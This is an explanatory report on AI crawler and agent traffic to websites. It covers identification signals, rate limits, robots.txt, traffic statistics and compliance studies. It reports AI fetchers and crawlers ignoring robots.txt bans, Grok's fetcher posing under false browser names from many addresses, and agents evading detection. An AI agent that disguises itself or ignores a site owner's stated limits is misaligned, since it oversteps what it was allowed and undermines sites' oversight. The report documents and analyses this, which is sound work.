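# Governing AI agent traffic on the open web: robots.txt, rate limits, CAPTCHAs, agent identification and payment

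## What is agent traffic, and what can a website tell about it?

Agent traffic consists of the requests that AI systems send to websites, either to collect pages in bulk or to carry out a task for a particular person. An AI agent in the narrower sense takes a goal from a user ("find me a hotel in Lisbon under €120 a night") and chooses its own steps, such as which sites to open, what to type into their search boxes, and when to stop. AI systems already account for a noticeable share of web requests, and most operators of the sites that receive these requests planned their capacity and income around human visitors.

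Automated visitors are not new. Search engines have long sent out crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk with no user waiting, and for about thirty years most site owners accepted the load because search results sent readers back. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, declared in July 2026 that this exchange no longer holds, since AI systems take the content and return few or no visitors. (They write for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites and sells several of the controls under discussion here. Much of the published analysis of agent traffic comes from the same company.)

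Human readers reached websites through browsers, which Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes as a compromise. Readers could view a page without giving the site access to their whole computer, and the site had its page displayed roughly as designed, with the advertisements beside the article. A program that fetches the text without displaying the page disrupts that arrangement. To respond, a site has to start from what it can learn about whoever sent the request, which is less than most people assume.

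### One request, step by step

Suppose a traveller clicks on a link to a hotel's room list. The traveller's browser is the client, and the machine that answers is the server (protocol documents call the site's own server the origin). The browser looks up the server's numeric address and opens a connection. In doing so it reveals its own IP address, the number that tells the network where to deliver the reply. A few messages then set up encryption, under a protocol named Transport Layer Security (TLS). Only after that does the browser send the request proper, which in its older text form looks like this (the hotel and the values are invented):

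```
GET /rooms?city=lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) Chrome/144.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
Accept-Language: en-GB
Cookie: session=8f31c2
```

The first line of the request names the page, and the remaining lines are headers. The User-Agent string is the name the client gives itself. The cookie is a token that the site stored in the browser on an earlier visit, which lets the site recognise a returning or logged-in customer. The server records when the request arrived and sends the page. If the page contains a script, the browser runs it, and the script can report the screen size, the installed fonts, the time zone, and how the visitor types and moves the mouse.

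Cloudflare sorts these signals by origin. A client must send an IP address and, on an encrypted connection, TLS messages. It can choose to send a User-Agent string and a login. The server adds its own observations, such as the time. None of these signals proves who is at the other end. A client can fake some of them, and many people share others.

A client cannot invent an IP address, since the reply would go elsewhere, but it can share or rent one. Everyone in an office, or behind a VPN (a service that relays its customers' traffic), may appear under a single address. Companies known as residential proxies rent out the addresses of ordinary households. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test websites and logged 1,383 visits by six AI agents, simpler tools and people. The cloud versions of two agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern,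 came from 35 and 34 networks, and a reputation service flagged only 1 to 2 percent of their addresses as data-centre machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent came from one network, and the service flagged 88 percent of its addresses. An IP address therefore reveals little except hosted agents whose operators make no effort to hide them.

The User-Agent string is even weaker evidence, because a client can put any text in it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that anyone can copy another client's string, and that even an honest agent running the Chromium browser may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. (Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not yet a standard, and it expires after six months at most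 and may be changed or replaced at any time.) *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refused an agent that declared itself as AI, and that most of those refusals vanished once the agent claimed to be a browser. A site that filters on the string alone therefore turns away agents that identify themselves honestly, while missing those that pose as browsers.

TLS messages are harder to disguise, because their structure depends on the software that produces them. But they identify only the software, which millions of people may use. Fayolle and colleagues found 21 distinct TLS fingerprints in their data. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, two agents that drive an ordinary Chrome browser, produced fingerprints that people using Chrome also produced. A client can delete cookies or arrive without them. The server times requests with its own clock, which the client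 can't alter, but the client can slow down or spread its requests over several addresses so that each address sends them at a slower rate.

Combining network, header and browser data works better. With all three, Fayolle and colleagues could tell every agent they tested from people and from the other agents. Some agents' "stealth" modes often made them easier to spot, apparently because the altered settings contradicted one another. This is good evidence that agents left traces in early 2026, but weaker evidence about next year's versions, because each trace belongs to a particular software configuration that its makers can change.

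### Four kinds of automated client

Site owners usually care about a program's purpose, but technical signals reveal little about it. Lee, in *The age of agents*, distinguishes crawlers from agents mainly by whom they work for. A crawler does one repetitive job for the company that runs it, whereas an agent does whatever an individual user has asked.

GPTBot is a typical crawler. OpenAI uses it to gather pages for training its models, publishes its name and IP ranges, and tells sites how to refuse it. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT-User, a user-triggered fetcher, which retrieves a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. Fetchers tend to be simple. Fayolle and colleagues left ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity out of their main tests because these assistants typically sent bare requests and ran no scripts, which made them trivial to detect.

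Google-Agent is a hosted agent, meaning it runs on Google's machines. It browses websites and performs actions on them at a user's request. Google added it to its public list of clients on March 20, 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*. Claude for Chrome is a local agent, an extension that operates the browser on the user's computer.

Companies and researchers define these categories differently. Google classifies Google-Agent as a user-triggered fetcher. Lee and Becker's "Agent" category includes both ChatGPT-User and AI systems that control a browser, while *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) separates the two. One source's count of "agents" may therefore include millions of simple page fetches that another source leaves out.

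When someone gives a task to a hosted agent, the user's own connection ends at the operator's data centre. A machine there opens a new connection to the website, using its own IP address, TLS software and browser. The website never receives the user's home IP address, device details or existing cookies. Wang and colleagues found that the hosted agent Manus reported the UTC time zone, six processor cores and no installed fonts, while ChatGPT Agent reported 13 cores and a single font, whichever operating system it named. These details describe a rented machine and are much the same for every customer of the service.

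Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats such agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the website. VPNs did something similar long before. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the company sees the difference as one of scale, because a site could once block intermediaries and ask people to switch them off, but that stops being practical if most visitors use one. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) had already pointed out that when a site blocks an agent platform to stop an attack, it also blocks all of that platform's honest customers.

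A local agent can pass for a person because it uses the household's IP address, the user's real browser and, often, the user's logged-in accounts. Most of the signals a website receives are therefore those of a real customer, and the remaining signal is behaviour. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site, and recorded their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Some agents pasted whole phrases at once. Others typed with gaps of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far faster and more evenly than any student. A classifier trained on browser characteristics alone scored about 0.82 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while one trained on behaviour scored above 0.99. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

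The behavioural result is strong for that setting, but it depends on a script running in the page and on the visitor doing something there. An agent that opens a page, reads it and leaves produces far less behaviour to analyse, and a developer can add human-looking pauses to an agent's actions.

### The same errand, by hand and by agent

In the hotel search, for illustration, a person might open 8 pages over four minutes, or one every 30 seconds. An agent with the same task has no reason to limit how many pages it opens, so it might open 40, several at a time, and finish in 8 seconds. It would have requested five times as many pages, at 150 times the rate.

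If the site can serve 100 pages a second, it can handle 3,000 people browsing at once but only 20 agents. The agents' speed and the number of pages they request cause different problems. If 3,000 users all send agents, the agents will request 120,000 pages in total, which the site could serve in 20 minutes if they waited their turn. If the users did the same searches by hand, the site would need four minutes. Queueing can therefore handle the burst, but somebody still has to pay for the fivefold increase in work, and a human visitor who arrives during those 20 minutes has to wait too.

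What the site can do about it depends on how the requests arrive:

- From one local agent, 40 requests come from a single household in 8 seconds. A simple cap per IP address will catch this.
- From 500 customers of one hosted agent, 20,000 requests come from a small group of data-centre addresses. The same cap will stop nearly all of them, although each customer wanted only a hotel.
- From one data collector using residential proxies, 40 requests come from 40 households. The cap does nothing.

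The last case is an instance of the Sybil problem, in which one party evades a per-identity limit by creating many identities. If a site allows *L* requests per identity, someone who wants *R* requests needs *R/L* identities, which cost *cR/L* in total at a price of *c* each. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, a target of 6,000 and addresses at one cent each (again invented figures), the limit adds a dollar to the collector's bill. Lowering *L* raises that cost, but it also restricts ordinary people who share an address. Sites try to correct for sharing by guesswork. In Cloudflare's example, a site that allows each client 10 requests a second might allow 100 to an address believed to be a VPN.

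Limits are therefore weak when clients can easily get new identities, as they can on the open web. A blocked client can open another account without damaging its reputation. Better identification alone does not solve this problem. Meunier and Major's draft gives each automated client a verifiable web address as its identifier. Their scheme is for clients that want a site to recognise them, and they say nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another.

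### Stated preferences and enforced limits

The available controls make more sense when sorted by the question each one addresses.

| Question | Control | Effect on the client |
|---|---|---|
| What does the site prefer? | robots.txt, a text file listing which automated clients may request which paths | None, unless the client chooses to comply |
| How much is the client requesting? | Rate limits (a cap per client in a period) and API quotas (a total allowance tied to an account or key for a programming interface) | The server refuses requests above the cap |
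| Is this a person? | CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software | The server withholds the page until the client passes |
| Who operates the client? | Signed requests | The site can apply its policy to an identifier it has verified |
| For whom does it act? | Delegation, a user's grant of limited authority in a form the site can check | The site can act against one user and spare the rest |
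| Will it pay? | Payment per request | The server withholds the page until the client pays |

Anonymous credentials fit into more than one row. They are tokens that let a client show it has stayed within an allowance without revealing the holder's identity.

The first row differs in kind from the others. A robots.txt file might contain these lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A site can use robots.txt to ask OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, to stay away from every page, but the server will still deliver any page that GPTBot requests. On a test site that Fayolle and colleagues set up with such a file, one of three simple download tools stopped because it complies by default. The other two never fetched the file. To enforce a restriction, the server itself must refuse the request, typically with status code 403 ("Forbidden") or 429 ("Too Many Requests"). This doesn't require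 the client's cooperation, but the server must recognise the client, so enforcement has all the weaknesses of the signals described above.

A site can enforce its rules on its own server, but more often now it leaves this to a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers stand in front of many sites, keep copies of their pages close to readers and filter incoming traffic. Fayolle and colleagues cite a count from May 2026 that put Cloudflare in front of 22.7 percent of websites. A default setting at such a company can therefore affect many sites at once. According to Lee and Becker, from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare blocks training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements for all newly added domains, unless the owner chooses otherwise. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* traces the refusals it measured to a few intermediaries and reports that most of these refusals appear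 in no published policy. A CDN's filters still rely on the same signals as anyone else's. When Fayolle and colleagues ran plain download tools from university addresses, one free Cloudflare filter let them through even though the tools identified themselves, because it acted only on traffic from known data centres.

Browsers could also help websites check visits. Collins reported in *Keeping the internet authentic* (June 2026) that Cloudflare and browser makers were working together on a protocol to verify legitimate visits by people and AI agents.

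Finally, the operator can restrain its own agents before they send a request, though operators disagree about how much restraint to apply. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person initiated the visit. Perplexity says its equivalent generally ignores the file, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect it, as Search Engine Journal reported. A site has no direct way to make an operator adopt the stricter policy. But for a hosted agent, only the operator routinely knows which user is behind a given request.

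## How much agent traffic is there, and what does it cost websites?

Most published estimates of agent traffic come from companies that filter requests for many sites, because a single site's data covers only its own visitors. Cloudflare, Thales, HUMAN Security, DataDome, Akamai and Fastly all sell bot controls, so each has a commercial reason to make automated traffic look large. Their figures are still the best available, but the companies count quite different things.

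### What the headline figures count

The best-known figure comes from Cloudflare. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that on June 3, 2026, the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people online for the first time, with about 57.5 percent of requests. Cloudflare scores each request and, according to its *Glossary*, classes a score of 1 to 29 as likely automated. By default, the chart behind Prince's figure covers only requests for HTML, the files that hold the text and structure of web pages, and leaves out images, scripts, fonts and calls to programming interfaces.

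People still make most requests when all types are counted, not only requests for pages. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, reports that bots made 35.49 percent of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13 percent a year earlier. Bots can make most page requests but a minority of all requests, because a browser that opens a page also fetches its pictures and scripts, while a simple crawler often takes only the text. Suppose bots make 575 of every 1,000 page requests and people make 425. If each page a person opens leads to 2.5 times as many requests as each page a bot opens, the bots' share of all requests is 575 / (575 + 2.5 × 425), or about 35 percent.

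Mixing the two counts suggests a surge that didn't happen. In *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026), FlowingData compared the June figure with 30 percent nine months earlier and wondered whether 90 percent would come next. The 30 percent figure matches bots' share of all requests. Cloudflare (2025) described the public chart in its annual review as covering every content type, and Cloudflare (2026) added a filter for web pages on May 20, two weeks before Prince's announcement.

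The claim "for the first time" also doesn't hold up. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that people made 43.5 percent of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, so bots made about 56.5 percent. Unless Cloudflare classified bots differently for its annual review, bots' share of HTML requests in June 2026 was only about a percentage point above the 2025 average. Their share of all requests has grown by about five points in a year, which is substantial but much less dramatic.

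Thales, a French security company, reports that bots make up 53 percent of web traffic. IET's *AI bots account for more than half of all web traffic* dates that figure to 2025. TechnologyChecker attributes such high totals to security firms protecting the places where automated abuse concentrates, such as login pages, checkouts and programming interfaces. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) says Thales dates bots passing half of traffic to 2023, but Thales' *Bots now make up nearly half of all internet traffic globally* (2024) put their share at 49.6 percent that year.

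Fastly, which runs a content delivery network, has a much lower number. The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026) puts Fastly's traffic at 29 percent bots and 71 percent people. That is within about a point of the bot share of all requests on Cloudflare for the same quarter. If Fastly also counts all requests, the agreement between two networks with different customers is decent evidence that bots made roughly three in ten requests that quarter.

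All of these totals depend on detection, so they can be too high or too low. A local agent driving an ordinary browser may count as a person. A scraper that uses a well-known crawler's name may count as that crawler, and DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* found that impostors used the name of Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta's training crawler, most often in early 2026. Changes in classification can also look like changes in traffic. On September 24, 2026, Cloudflare's worldwide bot share rose abruptly by about two points, with jumps on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classes as automated, which seems more plausible than habits changing in three countries at once.

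### Mostly crawlers, few agents

Most bot traffic on Cloudflare's network has nothing to do with agents, and much of it isn't AI, though SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed all of it to "agentic bots". In 2025, non-AI bots made 47.9 percent of HTML requests on the network. Googlebot, which crawls for both search and AI training, made 4.5 percent, and all other AI bots together made 4.2 percent. Rynne Whitnah of IBM made the same point about the June announcement, saying that scrapers and search indexers have long outnumbered people.

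Most AI traffic is bulk collection. TechnologyChecker attributes 47.62 percent of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026 to training, 38.86 percent to crawlers with mixed purposes, 8.26 percent to search and 3.66 percent to "user action", meaning pages fetched because somebody asked a question. The last figure is probably too low. Anthropic's user-triggered fetcher alone made 5.72 percent of requests from verified bots in September, compared with 7.16 percent for Meta-ExternalAgent. The 3.66 and 5.72 percent figures are shares of different totals, but they are hard to reconcile unless Cloudflare's count by purpose leaves out Anthropic's fetcher.

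HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) has the most quoted growth figure for agents specifically. On the sites the company protects, traffic from agents and agentic browsers (browsers with an AI agent built in) grew 7,851 percent year over year, or about eightyfold, while overall monthly AI-driven traffic rose 187 percent between January and December 2025. After that growth, agents made up 1.7 percent of AI-driven traffic in December. Training crawlers made up 74 percent, and what HUMAN calls AI scrapers, which collect fresh information for AI products, made up 24 percent.

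The 1.7 percent is a share of AI-driven traffic, though it is easy to misread as a share of all traffic. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* quotes a HUMAN representative as saying that about 2 percent of observed online traffic was agentic and about half was automated. But if only half of traffic was automated, AI-driven traffic was at most half of the total, and agents were at most 0.85 percent (1.7 percent of half). By the report's own definitions, agents therefore made up less than 1 percent of all traffic in December 2025, unless the representative was describing a later period.

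User-triggered fetchers make up a much larger share of AI traffic at HUMAN than at Cloudflare. ChatGPT-User accounted for 31.8 percent of HUMAN's AI-driven traffic in 2025, nearly the same share as HUMAN assigns to scrapers (31.9 percent). So about a third of the AI traffic reaching HUMAN's customers may have begun with a person's question. Those customers include many shops, media companies and travel sites, where people have reason to ask for current prices and news.

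DataDome has newer figures, for 2026, but uses "AI agent" in a much wider sense. *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (DataDome, 2026) counts 17.7 billion AI agent requests from April to June, including those from training crawlers. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the total reached nearly 25 billion in the third quarter and that two of Meta's crawlers made 49.7 percent of those requests. Agentic browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, about 0.7 percent of the quarter's average monthly total.

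These small numbers are growing quickly but unevenly. Agentic browser traffic more than quadrupled in September, from 12.5 million requests in August, and a third of September's total came from Muse, an agent that Meta made fully available only on September 22. Over the same quarter, traffic from Perplexity's browser, Comet, fell by 65 percent. Akamai noted a decline in agentic traffic in December 2025, while total AI bot traffic grew 1.42-fold. On September 30, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) called agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, which is consistent with a share near 1 percent. A single product launch can still change the trend, so extrapolating from a few months of data would be unwise.

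Akamai's *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) reports that AI bots made up 47.9 percent of commerce traffic on the company's network in December 2025, more than ten times Cloudflare's 2025 average for web pages. Shops attract more AI crawling than most sites, but much of the gap probably comes from a difference in what the two companies call an AI bot.

### Why some requests cost more than others

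Every crawl uses bandwidth, computing resources and log storage and may add to a CDN bill, as TechRadar's *Meta's AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* notes. But the cost per request varies greatly, mainly because of caching.

When a CDN already holds a copy of a page, it can send that copy with little effort, which is called a cache hit. If nobody has requested the page recently, the CDN probably has no copy and must pass the request to the origin, the site's own server. The origin may then have to run a program, query a database and assemble the page before sending it over a longer network path. Some pages miss the cache almost every time. For example, a hotel's availability for particular dates depends on the search and the rooms left, so a stored copy is of little use.

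Human readers mostly request popular pages, while crawlers request pages across the whole site. In a hypothetical example, a site receives a million requests a day and its CDN answers 95 percent of them from cache, leaving 50,000 for the origin server. A crawler then adds 100,000 requests for obscure pages, and the cache can answer only 20 percent of those, so another 80,000 reach the origin. Total traffic has risen by 10 percent, but requests to the origin have risen by 160 percent, to 130,000.

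The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, the requests that its core data centres had to answer. Bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, which the foundation attributed largely to automated programs collecting its openly licensed images.

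Smaller projects have less spare capacity. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025) that AI crawlers were causing dozens of brief outages a week. The crawlers requested pages that take a lot of computation to generate, such as the line-by-line history of source files, from tens of thousands of mostly residential addresses. Each address made no more than one request in any period that SourceHut measured, so a per-address rate limit would not have caught them. These are operators' own accounts of crawler traffic, and DeVault could only infer who was behind it. Comparable accounts of agents taking a site down are much harder to find, as expected if agents make up so little of the traffic.

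Galilee, Papper and Galloni, in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, report that much of the traffic from well-behaved bots on Cloudflare's network needlessly refetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. They count billions of such requests but give no percentage, so it's unclear how much of the total load a site could avoid.

Crawlers can already avoid some repeat downloads by making conditional requests. The client tells the server which version of a page it holds, and if the page has not changed, the server can answer with status code 304 ("Not Modified") instead of sending it again. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler, which did not use this check, downloaded 73 terabytes from it in May 2024, at a cost of more than $5,000 in bandwidth. Conditional requests save bandwidth, but the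 server still has to handle them, and sometimes has to rebuild a page to find out whether it has changed.

### Overload, lost revenue and abuse

Overload depends on how many requests arrive, how quickly, and how much work each one takes. A crawler with a bug can do as much damage as a hostile one. Slower crawling, better caching and caps on requests all help. Spare capacity also helps, but a site has to buy it in advance, and Pogorelec reports that third-quarter growth had outdated capacity plans based on second-quarter averages.

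Crawlers can reduce a site's revenue without overloading it. A crawler that takes one cached article a minute costs a newspaper almost nothing to serve, but if an AI system then answers readers' questions from that article, they may never visit the page and see its advertisements. According to TechnologyChecker, in the third quarter of 2026 Perplexity crawled 1,083 pages for every visitor it sent back, Anthropic 988, OpenAI 309 and Google 4.88. These ratios are volatile (Anthropic's was 5,143 a quarter earlier), and they don't count visitors whose browser or app doesn't report where they came from.

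Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that human traffic fell by as much as 40 percent in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. This is weaker evidence that crawling reduces readership than it appears, because the figure describes the worst cases and readers may have moved to AI answers whether or not a particular site was crawled heavily. If crawling does reduce a publisher's readership, a rate limit won't bring those readers back, but the publisher can refuse access or ask for payment.

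The same visit might be welcome to a shop, which doesn't much mind if an agent ignores the advertisements as long as it buys something. Galilee and colleagues warn that blocking an agent can mean blocking the customer who sent it. HUMAN found that 77 percent of agent activity in 2025 was on product and search pages and 2.3 percent was at checkout.

Abuse covers fraud and other hostile acts, and most of it doesn't need an AI agent. In 2025, HUMAN flagged an average of 402,000 attempts per organisation to compromise accounts after login, more than four times the 2024 figure. Carding, in which criminals test stolen card numbers on a shop's payment page, had risen 250 percent since 2022. There are also early signs of abuse through agents. In traffic from publicly exposed installations of OpenClaw, HUMAN's researchers found some installations faking visits from social media and others probing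 web applications for hidden directories.

The number of requests is a poor guide to the harm from fraud, because a single request can empty an account. Ordinary agents also increasingly visit the kinds of pages that fraudsters target. DataDome reports that Muse's daily traffic rose and fell with people's use rather than following a crawl schedule, and that 8.9 percent of requests in a sample reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. An agent that compares products quickly and then pays could be working for a shopper or for a thief with a stolen card, and HUMAN concedes that the two behave alike. To tell them apart, a shop needs to know on whose authority the agent is acting, which it can't learn from a request count or a CAPTCHA.

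## Do AI crawlers and agents obey robots.txt?

The training crawlers of the largest AI companies mostly obey robots.txt, but many user-triggered fetchers do not. Compliance also depends on how a site words its rules.

Martijn Koster, an early web developer, proposed the file in 1994, when the main worry was that crawlers would overload small servers. Crawler operators followed it as a convention until 2022, when the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309. Koster and three co-authors wrote there that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". (The file's legal weight is a separate matter.)

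### How a crawler reads the file

Suppose the hotel from the earlier example publishes this file at hotel.example/robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: anthropic-ai
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

A group in robots.txt is one or more User-agent lines followed by rules, and a crawler looks for a group that names it. GPTBot follows the second group, which names it, and ignores the first, because the asterisk covers only crawlers that no other group names.

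Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path applies, whatever the order of the lines. `/press/awards` matches both `/` and `/press/`, and `/press/` is longer, so GPTBot may fetch that page. `/rooms` matches only `/`, so GPTBot should not fetch it. If an Allow and a Disallow of equal length both match, the Allow applies.

Bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler, has no group of its own here, so it follows the asterisk group. It may fetch `/rooms` and `/search/help` but no other page whose address begins with `/search`. If the hotel added a group for Bingbot containing only `Allow: /`, Bingbot could fetch the search pages too, since it would no longer follow the asterisk group. The sample file in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) works the same way. Its ban on the `/secret/` directory applies to every crawler except Googlebot, which has its own group, and two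 OpenAI bots, which have a stricter ban of their own.

The dependence on names causes more trouble. The hotel's owner may have written `anthropic-ai` to keep out Anthropic, but Anthropic's training crawler is called ClaudeBot. Because no group in the file has that name, ClaudeBot follows the rules under the asterisk and may fetch `/rooms` without breaking any of them. This mistake was once very common. In April 2024, Cui, Zha and colleagues collected files from 582,281 websites. Their paper, *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, lists 2,746 sites with rules for anthropic-ai but only 66 with rules for ClaudeBot. Some owners do keep up with the names. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 37.5 percent of the sites it crawled block ClaudeBot and 34.2 percent block anthropic-ai.

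Even if a site blocks every crawler an AI company runs, the company may still get the site's content from other sources. Common Crawl, a non-profit, runs a crawler called CCBot and gives away the resulting archive, which many AI developers use for training. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's own bot conflicted with its rules for CCBot.

Most sites have no rules about AI. Calvano (2025) found in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that almost 21 percent of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025. In a broader sample of 668,523 sites from September 2026, about 13 percent had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

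### What happened when one site tightened its rules

The most detailed evidence on compliance comes from Duke University. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 of their institution's websites over 40 days and identified 130 bots that declared a name. They ran the main experiment on just one of those sites, a busy one, using four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each:

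- The baseline version left everything open except three minor paths.
- Version 1 added `Crawl-delay: 30`, which asks each bot to wait 30 seconds between requests. Crawl-delay is a common extension and isn't part of the standard.
- Version 2 closed the whole site except one section, `/page-data/`.
- Version 3 closed everything.

Eight bots, mostly search crawlers such as Googlebot and Bingbot, kept their access under versions 2 and 3. The researchers measured compliance with the delay as the share of gaps between a client's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two versions, they measured the share of requests that went to permitted pages, counting robots.txt itself as permitted. The averages give more weight to busier bots.

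| Type of bot | 30-second delay (%) | One section open (%) | Full ban (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0 | 13.1 | 100.0 |
| AI data scrapers | 56.0 | 35.2 | 77.1 |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5 | 67.3 | 34.8 |
| Search-optimisation (SEO) crawlers | 64.5 | 83.2 | 63.9 |
| Search engine crawlers | 77.7 | 36.5 | 18.6 |
| Fetchers (such as link previews) | 92.7 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| Intelligence gatherers | 80.9 | 37.2 | 9.4 |
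| Headless browsers (run without a screen) | 3.6 | 27.8 | 1.1 |
| Other | 48.6 | 11.9 | 1.6 |
| Average | 61.8 | 31.4 | 26.1 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. Average compliance does fall, but the average for the crawl delay overstates how much bots responded to that rule. Many of them already left 30 seconds between requests under the baseline file, and a client that made a single request counted as fully compliant. A fairer test compares each bot with its own earlier behaviour. By that test, only six bots moved significantly towards compliance when the delay was introduced, whereas twelve did so under the full ban, even though a larger share of requests violated the ban.

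The scores for AI assistants are identical to those of one bot, ChatGPT-User, so they are weak evidence about assistants in general. Search engine crawlers scored low as a category, even though four that had no exemption (Coc Coc's crawler, PetalBot, SemanticScholarBot and SeznamBot) scored between 92.9 and 100 percent under the full ban. Busier crawlers must have pulled the average down, possibly including some that the file still allowed.

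Compliance with the full ban varied widely among individual AI bots. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and ChatGPT-User scored 100 percent, while PerplexityBot scored 20.2 percent, Apple's Applebot 4.3 percent and ByteDance's Bytespider 2.8 percent. Of those last three companies, only Apple had promised to respect robots.txt.

Some of the violations may come from bots that never saw the new rules. Nine of 34 bots never requested robots.txt during the delay experiment, and 15 of 47 never requested it in each of the stricter experiments. Google's convention is to recheck the file every 24 hours, and other operators often follow it. On three other sites, fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once every week. A site that changes its file in response to a sudden crawl could therefore wait a long time for the change to have any effect.

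Impostors probably explain less. Kim and colleagues looked for bots whose requests came almost entirely from one network and treated requests under the same name from other networks as suspect. They found 33 suspect requests out of 9,103 under Googlebot's name and 381 out of 15,132 under Baiduspider's, although the university's filters had probably already removed other impostors.

This is the best controlled evidence available, but it comes from one university site in early 2025, with no second site keeping its rules unchanged for comparison. The compliance scores also cover only bots that identified themselves. Operators willing to disguise their bots are presumably less likely to obey robots.txt, so compliance across all automated traffic is probably lower.

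### Assistants have a worse record than crawlers

Liu and colleagues at UC San Diego set up two websites that banned AI crawlers in robots.txt and logged visits for six months, until March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed the ban, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Applebot. Bytespider fetched robots.txt and ignored it, and ChatGPT-User made one unexplained visit without fetching it. The Applebot result contradicts the Duke data, and I see nothing obvious in either study's design that explains the difference.

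Liu and colleagues then asked assistants to open the banned pages. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read robots.txt and did not open the pages. The researchers also tested 23 third-party fetchers through apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it.

ChatGPT-User obeyed total bans at both Duke and San Diego but often violated partial ones. When one section of the Duke site was left open, only 13.1 percent of its requests complied. Cui and colleagues disallowed a single directory on their own server in March 2025, and their log shows ChatGPT-User fetching robots.txt and then a page from that directory within the same second. All three results could be explained by a fetcher that checks only whether a site has banned it outright, but nobody tested that explanation directly.

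*Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, an undated test by the trade publication Search Engine World, covers more products. The testers gave each of 12 assistants two secret web addresses, one allowed and one disallowed by robots.txt, and asked it to summarise each page and repeat a reference number printed there. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page, but the other nine did. Grok's requests came from 17 IP addresses in several countries under false browser names. Microsoft Copilot's came through Diffbot, an outside scraping company, and looked like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. One manual round on one site can't establish a general rate, but it shows that searching a site's logs for AI bot names would miss many of these visits.

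TollBit, which monitors bots and sells publishers a way to charge them, has by far the largest sample. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, its report for the first half of 2026 covers 3,906 publishers, of which 456 are European. The percentages in it have several different denominators, which Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* sets out as follows:

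- About 15 percent of the AI page fetchers identified on European sites reached pages that those sites had closed. This is a share of fetchers, not of sites.
- ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached closed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose files named that bot.
- Of all European sites in the sample, 9 percent disallow Claude-User and 13 percent disallow Perplexity-User. In North America the figure is 26 percent for each.

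The first figure does not continue the series in TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*, which measured the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt (13.26 percent in the second quarter of 2025). PPC Land points out that a bot can't violate a rule that doesn't exist, so a low count for a newer fetcher is weak evidence of good behaviour. TollBit counts every request to a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, whether or not the operator has promised to obey the file. The figures for OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, therefore show how often it went against a site's wishes, which OpenAI no longer promises to follow.

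### Does the file cover a user's request?

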